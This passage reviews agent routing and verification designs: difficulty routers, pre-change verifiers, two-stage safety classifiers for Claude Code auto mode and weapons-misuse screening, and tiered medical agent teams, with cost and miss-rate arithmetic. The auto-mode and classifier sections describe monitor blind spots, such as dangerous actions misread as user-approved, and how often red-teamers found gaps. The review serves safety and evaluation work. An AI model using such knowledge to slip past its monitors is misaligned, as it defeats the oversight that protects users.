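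SpecAgent depends on a reasonably competent small model. On a set of long office workflows, the small model solved 6.8% of tasks, the large one 15.2% and SpecAgent 10.5%. The savings can also be too small to justify the extra errors. In a test on 101 tasks with real tools and commercial prices, SpecAgent saved between $0.27 and $3.37 in total, depending on which large model it used, and failed on 9 to 13 more tasks than that model alone. That is a saving of 2 to 37 cents per additional failure, before subtracting the cost of running the small model. An operator willing to pay more than that to avoid an error would do better to use the large model for everything.

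### A router with a latch

SpecAgent reviews every change, whereas Chen and colleagues put a difficulty router in front of a similar check so that routine conversations skip it. After each customer message, the system sends the conversation so far to the agent's own model, without tools, and asks it to answer SIMPLE or COMPLEX. If the answer is SIMPLE, the conversation stays with the ordinary agent, which changes records without further checks.

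The retail prompt lists signs of operational coupling, such as a fallback, and adds "when unsure, choose COMPLEX". The airline prompt instead defaults to SIMPLE and allows COMPLEX only with clear evidence that the agent will carry out at least two separate changes. Chen and colleagues made the airline prompt stricter because a customer may mention several flights and passengers but need only one change, or ask for something the airline will refuse.

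The router's first COMPLEX answer sets a latch that keeps the rest of the conversation on the careful path, and the router stops running. Without the latch, the router could take the conversation off that path between the customer's request and the refund, and the refund would go through unchecked.

On the careful path, the agent's instructions treat speaking to the customer as an action on par with using a tool, so the agent can ask about a conflict before it acts. The pre-write verifier, which is the same model with a larger reasoning allowance, examines any change the agent proposes. Its prompt instructs it to check whether the change would leave all the customer's requests satisfied, whether it could block a later request, whether every detail is right, and whether it respects limits the customer set earlier.

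For the exchange-or-refund request, the router should answer COMPLEX at the first message. What happens after the stock check depends on the action the agent proposes:

| Verifier's decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep the action | Blue is out of stock, and the agent proposes refunding the shirt to the card that paid for it |
| Correct the action | The agent proposes refunding the whole order instead of the shirt |
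| Ask the customer | Two shades of blue are in stock |
| Block the action | The agent proposes an exchange, although the stock record shows no blue shirts |

One of the test tasks has the same structure. A customer returns items from two orders and wants each refund to go to the payment method used for the other order, or to the original method if that isn't allowed. The ordinary agent committed to the first option, which the shop's policy forbids. The routed agent followed the customer's fallback instruction and used the original payment methods.

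Three smaller safeguards address recurring mistakes. The first prompts the agent to act if it asks a customer to reconfirm a change. The second catches calls that use the wrong tool or format, and the third compares a proposed change with the records the agent has already retrieved.

The design can miss a difficulty that first appears in the shop's records. The router runs only when the customer writes, so if the agent finds the same shirt in two orders and immediately records a return, nothing checks that decision. Service policies that require the customer to confirm every change reduce this risk, because the router runs again when the customer confirms.

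### Results on retail tasks

Chen and colleagues ran 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench four times each, and counted a task as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They had a model read transcripts of the ordinary agent's runs and mark any run with an operational conflict, such as several changes, incompatible wishes, a fallback, or a constraint that emerged late. They counted a task as conflicted if at least two of its four runs were marked, which gave 61 conflicted tasks.

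The table shows how many tasks passed with the ordinary agent and with the routed system. Subtracting the conflicted tasks from the total gives the figures for the other 53.

| Simulated customer / agent | 61 conflicted tasks | Other 53 tasks | All 114 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 (main setup) | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 | 67 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 / ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 | 96 → 89 |
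| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 | 89 → 93 |

Passes on the conflicted tasks rose in all three setups, but no single increase is large enough to rule out chance. The choice of simulated customer affected the results more than the routing did. With the same ordinary agent, replacing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3.5 as the customer raised the total from 67 to 89.

If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the loss of 12 tasks with ChatGPT 5.5 is almost three standard errors, which is stronger statistical evidence than there is for any of the gains. Chen and colleagues say the totals are mixed because routine tasks dilute the benefit. Dilution would explain a smaller gain, but not why passes on routine tasks fell by a quarter.

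The loss is especially puzzling because they state that every retail task the router escalated was among the 61. If so, the other 53 tasks went through the ordinary workflow both times, and only the router's one-word answers differed. But they give detailed routing counts only for the main setup. ChatGPT 5.5 may have escalated some routine tasks, since the retail prompt includes an instruction to escalate when unsure, and the careful path may then have made them fail. The smaller safeguards may also have been active outside the careful path, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, such as the model version. A count of escalations in this setup would show whether the first explanation is possible.

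In the main setup, the router escalated only 29 of 456 runs. These covered 21 of the 61 conflicted tasks and none of the other 53 tasks, so 40 conflicted tasks never reached the careful path. Most conflicts emerged only during a conversation, such as when a preferred item turned out to be unavailable or the payment method changed just before the customer confirmed.

These small numbers also limit how much of the gain the careful path can explain. At most eight of the 21 tasks could have escalated in more than one run. Each of the other tasks used the ordinary workflow in at least three of its four runs, so whether it passed depended mostly on runs that the new design did not affect.

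### Airline tasks and costs

The airline test had 50 tasks, 20 of them conflicted, and the results were more consistent:

| Simulated customer / agent | 20 conflicted tasks | Other 30 tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 9 → 13 | 25 → 26 | 34 → 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 / ChatGPT 5.5 | 11 → 13 | 26 → 29 | 37 → 42 |

The two prompts did the opposite of what their defaults suggest. With the Gemini agent, the cautious retail prompt escalated 12% of runs on conflicted tasks, while the stricter airline prompt escalated all 80 of its runs, 49 of them at the customer's first message. The wording of a default is therefore a poor guide to how often a router will escalate, so operators have to measure the rate. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the other 30 airline tasks escalated, so the number of needless escalations is unknown.

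Some of the airline gains probably did not come from the verifier. In one task, a customer asked to remove a bag, which the airline prohibits, and to switch to a nonstop flight, which was allowed. The ordinary agent explained the bag rule and got the customer's confirmation for the new flight, but never made the change. The verifier runs before a change is made, so it cannot catch one that the agent never proposes. The prompt to act after confirmation is a more likely remedy, but Chen and colleagues did not test the parts of their design separately.

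They also give no figures for tokens or money. For eight retail tasks that went from failing to passing after escalation, they compare one failing run and one passing run per task. The average time rose from 36 to 74 seconds, and the average number of tool calls rose from 4.6 to 9.5. For five airline tasks that also went from failing to passing, the average time fell from 416 to 336 seconds. The comparison covers only tasks on which the design succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how much time and how many tool calls the design uses on average.

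They also didn't test a version that sent every conversation down the careful path, so we can't tell from their results whether the router did better than checking every change would have.

### Checking every change

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a verifier with no router in front of it. Before every change to a record, a separate call to the agent's model reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist derived from that policy. If a requirement is missing, the verifier blocks the change and tells the agent what to do next. The paper used the same 50 airline tasks, but counted a task as passed only if all four runs succeeded. It also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks changes with program code.

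| Agent | No check | Checks in code | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the whole gain came from requests the agent should have refused. The number of passes on tasks that required a change stayed the same. In retail, where only 7 of the 114 tasks called for a refusal, GPT 5.4 passed 68 tasks without the verifier and 69 with it. A version without the checklist passed 62. A check before each change may therefore be better at stopping forbidden changes than at helping an agent complete complicated permitted ones.

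The verifier sometimes caused failures too. In one airline task, the customer clearly confirmed the change and the payment, but the verifier blocked the change because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". The Gemini agent passed this task four times out of four without the verifier and once with it. If ChatGPT 5.5 did escalate routine tasks in the retail test, mistakes like this could explain some of the lost passes.

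The verifier's independence may also matter. When Kang and colleagues returned each proposed change to the GPT 5.4 agent for a second look, with the same policy and checklist, it passed 25 of the 50 airline tasks. It passed 23 with no check and 29 with the separate verifier. The four-task difference between the two checks is small, but it is consistent with the weakness of self-criticism in other tests. Chen and colleagues' verifier resembles the second look, as it asks the agent's own model to reconsider.

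Checking every change added fairly little overhead. With GPT 5.4, the verifier ran 1.27 times per airline task, and the average time rose from 32 to 45 seconds. Using a smaller model as the verifier removed almost all of the delay and kept half of the gain. A router could therefore save only about one check per conversation, yet it needs its own model call after each customer message until it escalates. In Chen and colleagues' retail examples, customers sent six or seven messages. Each router call writes only one word but has to read the whole conversation, so the router could use as much computation as the checks it avoids. The stronger reason to use a router is to keep the verifier from mistakenly blocking routine changes.

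Some checks don't require a model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests rules written in code that read the database before a change, for example to check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. On the airline tasks, these rules prevented a meaningful share of the failures in which the agent left the records in the wrong state without any error message. But it is hard to write code that determines whether a customer has agreed to something. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. When they tested a version of their verifier without access to the conversation, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded. An operator can use code for rules about records and a model for rules about what people said.

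In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) checked every action, including messages and lookups. They used two small open models, and in each test the same model planned, acted and verified. Token use rose to 2.0–2.8 times the original amount. When at least one action was blocked, the agent completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the complex retail tasks. A block is only useful if the agent can find an acceptable alternative, so a weak agent may need a stronger model or a person to take over.

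### A fast check and a slow check

Two-stage screening is a cascade of checks, in which a slow check examines only what a fast one flags. If the fast check costs c₁, the slow one costs c₂ and the fast one flags a share f of the cases, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

The fast check can raise many false alarms, because the slow one can clear them, but it must miss few problems, because nothing re-examines the cases it lets through. Chen and colleagues' router, which has a similar position in their system, let through 88% of the retail runs on tasks marked as conflicted.

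Two-stage screening also limits false alarms. When bad cases are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, because there are so many more harmless cases. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission for each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, often with little attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic replacement for this approval.

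Auto mode first sorts actions by consequence. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, since the user can review those through version control. Shell commands, web requests and other actions with more potential for harm go to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier immediately outputs yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's cached text.

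The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a bad action. If it blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
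|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allowed about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 real actions, but the 17% miss rate is based on only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

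Suppose that 100,000 actions reach the classifier and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the measured rates, the results would be:

| | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The slow second stage runs on fewer than 9% of the actions. It prevents about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, or roughly 780 needless blocks prevented for each additional miss. If a needless block costs the user 10 cents in time and tokens, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous action costs less than about $78. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, this limit rises to about $780. Deleting a production database would usually cost far more than either amount, which is a reason to give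 such actions a stricter rule or a human reviewer instead of the two-stage check.

### Comparison with human approval

Auto mode looks better when compared with manual approval by a tired user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

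The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, so the study may understate how careful people are with their own files. Ordinary users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Data from real use are consistent with the study. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

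The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic stopped charging those users for the classifier's tokens. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

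### Screening a provider's whole traffic

AI companies also use two-stage screening to stop people from obtaining dangerous information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic describe a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared four versions:

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the oldest version | Requests refused in normal use | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
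|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

In the version with two classifiers, the small one costs about a third as much as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. With the large classifier's cost set to 1, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so making it cheaper saves more than escalating less traffic. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving shown in the table, because a newer, more efficient large classifier had already reduced the cost to a third.

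The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. As in LEASH, the probe is a simple formula applied to a model's hidden states, here those of the main model as it writes its answer. It adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, so the classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate and the share of traffic sent to the classifier by running the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it affect users.

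A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 10 of those million requests were dangerous, at least 490 of the 500 refusals (98%) would be mistakes. The evidence for better protection is also weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the final version and five in 569,000 against the previous one, too few weaknesses to show a real difference between the versions.

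Other companies use similar methods. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI screens all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse in two steps: a fast classifier identifies the topic, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. OpenAI also monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

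## Tiers of medical agents

Hospitals sort cases by difficulty and consequence. A general practitioner treats most patients and refers some to a specialist, and a few need several departments. Since 2024, researchers have built multi-agent systems that copy this. These systems link an agent's role, the difficulty of a case and the level of review more explicitly than most other designs. However, the evidence for them comes mainly from exam questions and written scenarios.

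### MDAgents

In *MDAgents*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) built a system that decides how many agents a medical question needs. A moderator agent, playing a general practitioner, rates the question's complexity. A recruiter agent then chooses the clinician agents.

| Complexity | Who answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a common acute illness | One clinician agent, with three worked examples in its prompt | 14.7 seconds |
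| Moderate, with several interacting factors | A multidisciplinary team, whose agents exchange messages in rounds until they agree | 95.5 seconds |
| High, such as several chronic conditions or major trauma | An integrated care team, in which one group makes the first assessment, others diagnose and a last one reviews, each writing a report | 226 seconds |

If the multidisciplinary team disagrees, the moderator reads the discussion and gives each agent feedback. A decision-making agent writes the final answer from the discussion or the reports.

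Kim and colleagues tested MDAgents on 50 questions from each of ten medical benchmarks, nine of them with GPT-4. It had the highest accuracy on seven. Its largest lead over the best alternative was 5.2 points, or fewer than three questions out of 50, so the average over all ten benchmarks is more informative than any single win. MDAgents averaged 72.0%, compared with 60.9% for a direct answer and 63.5% for a single agent that reasoned several times and took the most common answer. With three agents, MDAgents made 9.3 model calls per question, while the single agent with several attempts made 6.0 and a fixed team of five made 20.3.

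Kim and colleagues also tested the complexity check against using the same tier for every question. On questions without images or video, MDAgents scored 81.2% when it chose the tier for each question, compared with 64.2% when it always used one clinician, 71.6% with the multidisciplinary team and 65.8% with the integrated care team.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the routes that MDAgents chose. It rated 64% of the text questions as high complexity, and those questions went to the integrated care team under both policies. The whole 15.4-point difference must therefore come from the other 36%, where the simpler routes would have to be about 43 points more accurate than the integrated care team. That team would have scored at most 57% on these easier questions and at least 70% on the hardest ones. An elaborate procedure can make answers to easy questions worse, but a pattern this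 extreme suggests that chance or some other difference between the runs contributed to the gain.

In a smaller, direct test of the moderator's choices, agents answered 25 exam questions ten times at each level of complexity. The moderator picked the most successful level about 81% of the time, but ten attempts are too few to identify the best level when two levels have similar success rates.

Extra information and feedback helped about as much as the rest of the design. MDAgents' average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with a tool that searches medical texts, to 77.6% with the moderator's review and to 80.3% with both. This 8.5-point gain equals MDAgents' lead over the single agent with several attempts. A single agent could also use the search tool.

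### MDAgents in later comparisons

*MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared MDAgents with other methods on 862 medical questions that most of the models tested had got wrong. The best combination of method and model was MDAgents running on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which averaged 35.1%. On its own, o3-mini scored 27.8%, or 32.7% when prompted to reason step by step. Changing the prompt therefore gave about two thirds of the gain, and the remaining 2.4 points could be due to chance.

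The choice of model mattered more than the use of agent teams. Agent methods using the older GPT-4o scored 25–30%, and o3-mini alone matched them at about a tenth of the running cost. Shao and colleagues recommend upgrading the model before adding agents. Their comparison tests MDAgents' teams, but it provides little evidence on how much money its complexity check saves, because they had removed the easy questions and few routine ones remained.

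*MedAgentBoard* (2025) covers a wider range of medical work and reports less favourable results for multi-agent teams. The teams helped make automated clinical workflows more complete, but did not consistently beat strong single models on written questions. Specialised conventional methods generally did better than both teams and single models on medical images and predictions from health records.

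### Tiered Agentic Oversight

MDAgents fixes a case's route at the start and doesn't change it if the case turns out to be worse than it looked. Tiered Agentic Oversight (TAO), a 2025 system, can move a case to a higher tier after agents have examined it. TAO also has a different purpose, which is to judge how risky a case is and what should happen next.

A recruiter agent lists the experts a case needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist. A router then assigns each one to a tier. Up to three agents in tier 1 screen for obvious risks, up to two in tier 2 examine the case within their specialities, and one in tier 3 resolves whatever is still unclear. The agents are general-purpose models with different prompts.

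Each agent reports a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), its reasons, its confidence from 0 to 1, any recommended action, and a flag that says whether a higher tier should see the case. Agents in the same tier can also discuss the case and agree on a joint flag. A case moves from tier t to tier t + 1 if

(any agent in tier t raises its flag, or the joint flag is up) and tier t + 1 has an agent and tier t + 1 accepts the case

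When the case stops moving, a final decision agent reads every opinion, sets the overall risk and makes a recommendation.

A single agent can request escalation, which makes the system cautious, but the request can still fail in two ways. The router assigns all the agents before any of them has assessed the case, so a flag from tier 1 has no effect if the router put no agents in tier 2. The upper tier can also refuse the request after discussing the case with the tier below. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the requests it received and tier 3 accepted 70%. The TAO paper doesn't report how many refusals were correct, so they could have avoided unnecessary reviews or missed cases that needed escalation.

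### A wrong prescription

In one of the developers' examples, a doctor realises they prescribed a patient the wrong medicines a week earlier. The patient is 21, has kidney failure, receives dialysis at home and has a pacemaker for a slow heartbeat. The doctor asks for an apology text of about 50 words.

The recruiter asks for a pharmacist, a specialist in internal medicine and an expert in ethics or risk management. In tier 1, the pharmacist notes that this patient is unusually vulnerable to medication errors, rates the risk as high and escalates the case. Tier 2 agrees with the rating, advises the pharmacist to name specific drug interactions next time and escalates the case to tier 3. Tier 3 raises the risk to critical, partly because the doctor seems more concerned with the apology than with the patient's condition.

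The final decision agent keeps the critical rating. It recommends immediately identifying the medicines involved and the effects they have had, reporting the error, and consulting a lawyer. The published output doesn't include the message the doctor asked for.

Almost any model could write that message, so a router based only on the request's difficulty would keep it on the cheap procedure. TAO escalated it because its agents assess risk separately from difficulty.

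### Results on five benchmarks

The developers tested TAO on five sets of safety questions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and with o3, a stronger OpenAI model. Higher scores are better on the four sets below. Each cell gives TAO's score, then the best alternative's.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical advice | 58.3% / 50.1% | 55.1% / 50.4% |
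| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 93.4% / 92.1% | 90.1% / 90.1% |
| Medical triage | 57.9% / 54.5% | 62.2% / 60.4% |
| Resistance to misleading images in health consultations | 80.0% / 79.5% | 70.1% / 69.0% |

Only the first row shows a clear lead, and another language model judged the answers there. On triage with o3, TAO's 1.8-point lead over a single agent that reasoned step by step amounts to about one of the 62 scenarios. MDAgents scored 51.1% on triage with o3, below the 55.4% for a direct answer.

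The triage score measures only how well the system picks the answer that reflects a specified priority, such as fairness or aversion to risk. A high score is therefore not evidence that TAO can tell which patient needs a doctor first.

The fifth set, MedSafetyBench, contains requests that a model should refuse, such as breaking a patient's confidentiality. The TAO paper describes the score as harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, with lower scores being safer. A related benchmark in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a similar scale, on which 1 means the model refused and 5 means it fully complied.

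On that reading, TAO's scores of 4.88 with Gemini and 4.89 with o3 would mean that it complied with nearly every harmful request. MedAgents, an older fixed team, would be much safer at 3.28 with o3. But in another appendix table, a rise from 4.81 to 4.93 is described as an improvement. The developers probably reversed the scale when they reported the results, since commercial models tend to refuse many requests of this kind. Even on a reversed scale, TAO did not come first with either model.

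TAO took an average of 19 seconds per case, compared with 3.6 for a direct answer, and cost about six times as much. On triage it cost 21 times as much. These figures seem to rest on one sample from each benchmark. By these figures, TAO also cost less than a single direct answer on the multiple-choice questions, which is hard to believe because it makes several calls.

A fairer comparison gives majority voting the same number of agents as TAO. With six agents, TAO reached 68.6% on triage, while majority voting levelled off at about 62.8%. However, TAO's developers tried several ways of dividing the agents among the tiers and reported the best one for each number of agents, which favours TAO.

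### Strongest model first

The developers also removed one tier at a time. Safety fell most without tier 1, less without tier 2 and least without tier 3, and they conclude that the first tier is the most important. But tier 1 had three agents, tier 2 had two and tier 3 had one, so the number of agents removed could also explain this order. The test also used MedSafetyBench, so the direction of the effect depends on how the scale is read.

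Another test varied which models worked in which tier. Putting stronger models such as o1 in the lower tiers and weaker ones such as GPT-4o in the higher tiers was safer than the reverse, and nearly as safe as using the strongest model in every tier.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that running the best model on every clinical document is wasteful. It proposes cheap models for sorting, mid-priced ones for a broad first review, the best ones for ambiguous or risky cases, and people for whatever remains serious or unresolved. The best models filter out false alarms that would soon overload the human reviewers if the mid-priced models sent them straight on.

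The disagreement is about which agent detects dangerous cases. As in two-stage screening, no later tier re-examines a case that tier 1 does not escalate. The system therefore cannot catch more dangerous cases than tier 1 recognises, however good the upper tiers are.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous. A review costs 1 cent with a weak model and 10 cents with a strong one. The weak model detects 70% of the dangerous cases and the strong one 95%. Assume that tier 2 detects every dangerous case that reaches it.

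| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Cases sent to tier 2 | Cost | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 200 | $30 | 14 |
| Strong | Weak | 200 | $102 | 19 |
| Strong | Strong | 200 | $120 | 19 |
| Weak, but quicker to flag | Strong | 400 | $50 | 19, if it now recognises 95% |

Putting the strong model first costs $72 more than putting the weak one first and catches five more dangerous cases, which works out to $14.40 per additional case. That is clearly worth paying for a clinic, but probably not for a shop that risks only small refunds. Putting the strong model first saves only 15% compared with using it in both tiers, because tier 1 handles every case and so accounts for most of the cost.

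The last row shows when starting with a cheaper, weaker model can work, even in medicine. Flagging more cases can make up for the weak model's poor judgment, provided it rates dangerous cases as at least slightly suspicious. But if it classifies a dangerous case as just a polite request for an apology, no practical threshold will send the case to the strong model. A fixed rule that escalates every report of a medication error would do better and cost almost nothing.

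Trying a cheap procedure first is safer for code that a program can test than for medical decisions, because a missed drug interaction may go unnoticed until the patient becomes ill.

Strongest-first also has a weakness in TAO, where the final decision agent's prompt includes an instruction to consider tiers when weighing opinions, because higher tiers often have more expertise. With the strongest model in tier 1, this instruction could favour the weaker models in higher tiers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) looks for related failures in other medical systems, including correct minority warnings that never reach the final report and opinions that are given more weight because of which agent gave them.

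### Doctors in the top tier

TAO can also put a person in the top tier. In one test, TAO assessed 20 triage scenarios and then revised its assessments using feedback from a doctor. The number of correct answers rose from 8 (40%) to 12 (60%). The feedback corrected four answers and made no correct answer wrong. If feedback were equally likely to help or harm, all four changes would be improvements one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

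Six doctors had also answered the scenarios by themselves and averaged 51.8%, so TAO without help did worse than the average doctor. As in the larger triage test, a "wrong" answer may reflect only a different ethical priority, so the doctors' score is not a good measure of their clinical skill.

The doctors then rated TAO's work, and the developers measured how closely the ratings agreed, using a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. It was 0.61 for whether a case had needed human review, 0.26 for whether the recommendation was appropriate, and −0.10 for whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. The ratings are therefore some help in judging when to call a doctor, but hardly any in judging whether TAO's advice was safe.

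Agents tended to report high confidence when they requested human review. When an agent's confidence was above about 0.9, it had usually rated the risk as high or critical. The score measures confidence in the agent's own assessment, and high confidence that a patient is in danger is a good reason to call a doctor, although the developers describe the pattern as counterintuitive. A router that escalated only when confidence was low would have missed many of these cases.

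Reporting risk separately from confidence solves that problem, but neither measure will trigger escalation when an agent confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk. Operators can find such cases only by having someone check a sample of the cases the system didn't escalate.

### Successors and clinical use

Several systems from 2026 still match the number of agents to the case. *Adaptive Memory and Reflection Multi-Agent System for Medical Question Answering* (2026) is the closest to MDAgents. Its moderator also labels questions low, moderate or high, and the longest route adds a draft, a critique and a revision. The router in *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (2026) chooses specialists again at each stage as new evidence about the patient arrives, instead of fixing the whole team at the start.

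Other systems use a trained model instead of a prompted moderator. *Learning When to Collaborate* (2026) trains a policy for medical image questions that determines whether one agent is enough and, if not, how many to use. *Meissa* (2026) trains a single model on examples of agents working together, so that the model itself selects how much reasoning or tool use to apply to each case. This removes the need to run a team of frontier models for every difficult question.

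*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for routing between one agent and a medical team. Its classifier uses the symptoms, the number of specialities involved, how far they are likely to disagree, and the risk. Routing performed on average 10% better than the single agent alone and 5.5% better than the team alone. The team helped most when the evidence came from several specialities. When the evidence was consistent, the single agent often had the right answer and discussion introduced errors. This supports a complexity check better than MDAgents' ablation does, because it identifies which cases a team makes worse.

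*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising clinical agents, adjusts its checks to the patient's risk. It checks outputs more strictly in urgent work, where a missed problem is the greater danger. In less urgent work, where false alarms matter more, it favours correcting an output automatically over blocking it. It sends uncertain or unsafe outputs to staff and records their decisions. These records could supply the data that TAO lacks on whether an escalation was justified.

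*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) is the closest of these works to everyday care. It is a developer's account of an AI care agent already in use for administrative, clinical and preventive work. The developer tested the agent's safety in tiers before release, with emergency and primary care doctors making the final judgment on complex cases at the third tier. These were tiers of human review of test results, so the account is not evidence that passing live cases between tiers of agents makes patients safer. TAO's developers say their system still needs testing in real clinical workflows, including its effects on delay, patients' outcomes and how many alerts staff begin to ignore.

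## Routing errors and how they are detected

Once a router is in use, needless escalations are much easier to find than difficult cases it failed to escalate. Every escalation adds to the bill. In a cascade, the cheap procedure has already answered, so the operator can compare the two answers to see whether the escalation was needed. A missed case costs the expected low amount and leaves only one answer. The operator learns of it only if a customer complains, something goes wrong later, or the operator rechecks some of the cases that stayed on the cheap procedure.

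A manager who sees only the cost of escalation will tend to reduce it, because the savings appear sooner than the extra errors. LiteLLM's documentation describes a partial remedy called shadow evaluation, which reruns a sample of live requests through other router settings without changing the answers users receive. Every setting handles the same requests, so differences in cost and quality come from the settings. Someone still has to judge the answers, and an agent that issues refunds would need simulated tools for the second run so that it doesn't issue the same refund twice.

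### Urgent cases that look routine

Missed cases are most likely when the request contains no sign of a problem. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents that help patients book appointments, request refills and update their records. Each agent handled the same 1,200 scenarios, with another model playing the patient. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities. One was triage, which covered whether the agent asked enough questions, assessed the symptoms and recommended the right level of care. A score of 3 was a pass.

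The models differed more on triage than on any other quality, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. Both strong and weak agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but they did worse when the urgency was hidden, often behind an administrative request. For example, a patient who asks to change pharmacy may also be taking several medicines and have documented suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms. Agents often made simple changes like this without asking any questions.

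A model could do well on the other qualities and still triage poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of conversations on clinical safety and 95% on carrying out tasks correctly, but only 36% on triage. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60% on triage.

The exact rates depend on the graders, two models that scored triage about half a point lower than clinicians did. Both were also among the ten models tested and came first and second overall, although the models' names were hidden during grading. Two thirds of the scenarios were complicated by design, so failures would probably be less common with ordinary patients.

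The best triage began with two or three clinical questions. A router that classifies the first message, however well trained, cannot match this if the message leaves out the fact that matters. A patient might send "Please refill my medication" whether they are well or have just developed chest pain. In the benchmark, triage scores fell when patients were terse, stoic or sceptical and volunteered little.

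Asking screening questions first can also cost much less than escalating every request. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refill requests hide an urgent problem, and a nurse's review costs $5. Reviewing every request costs $5,000, or $250 per urgent case found. If two screening questions identify 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the others, the nurse reviews 65 requests for $325, or about $20 per urgent case found. The clinic still misses four urgent cases, so it may also want a fixed rule for the most dangerous medicines.

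Vatanparvar and colleagues then wrote screening and safety principles into an agent's instructions without changing its model. The agent's overall score rose by 0.21 points, and its pass rates reached nearly 99% on all six qualities. They used results from the same benchmark to write the instructions, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

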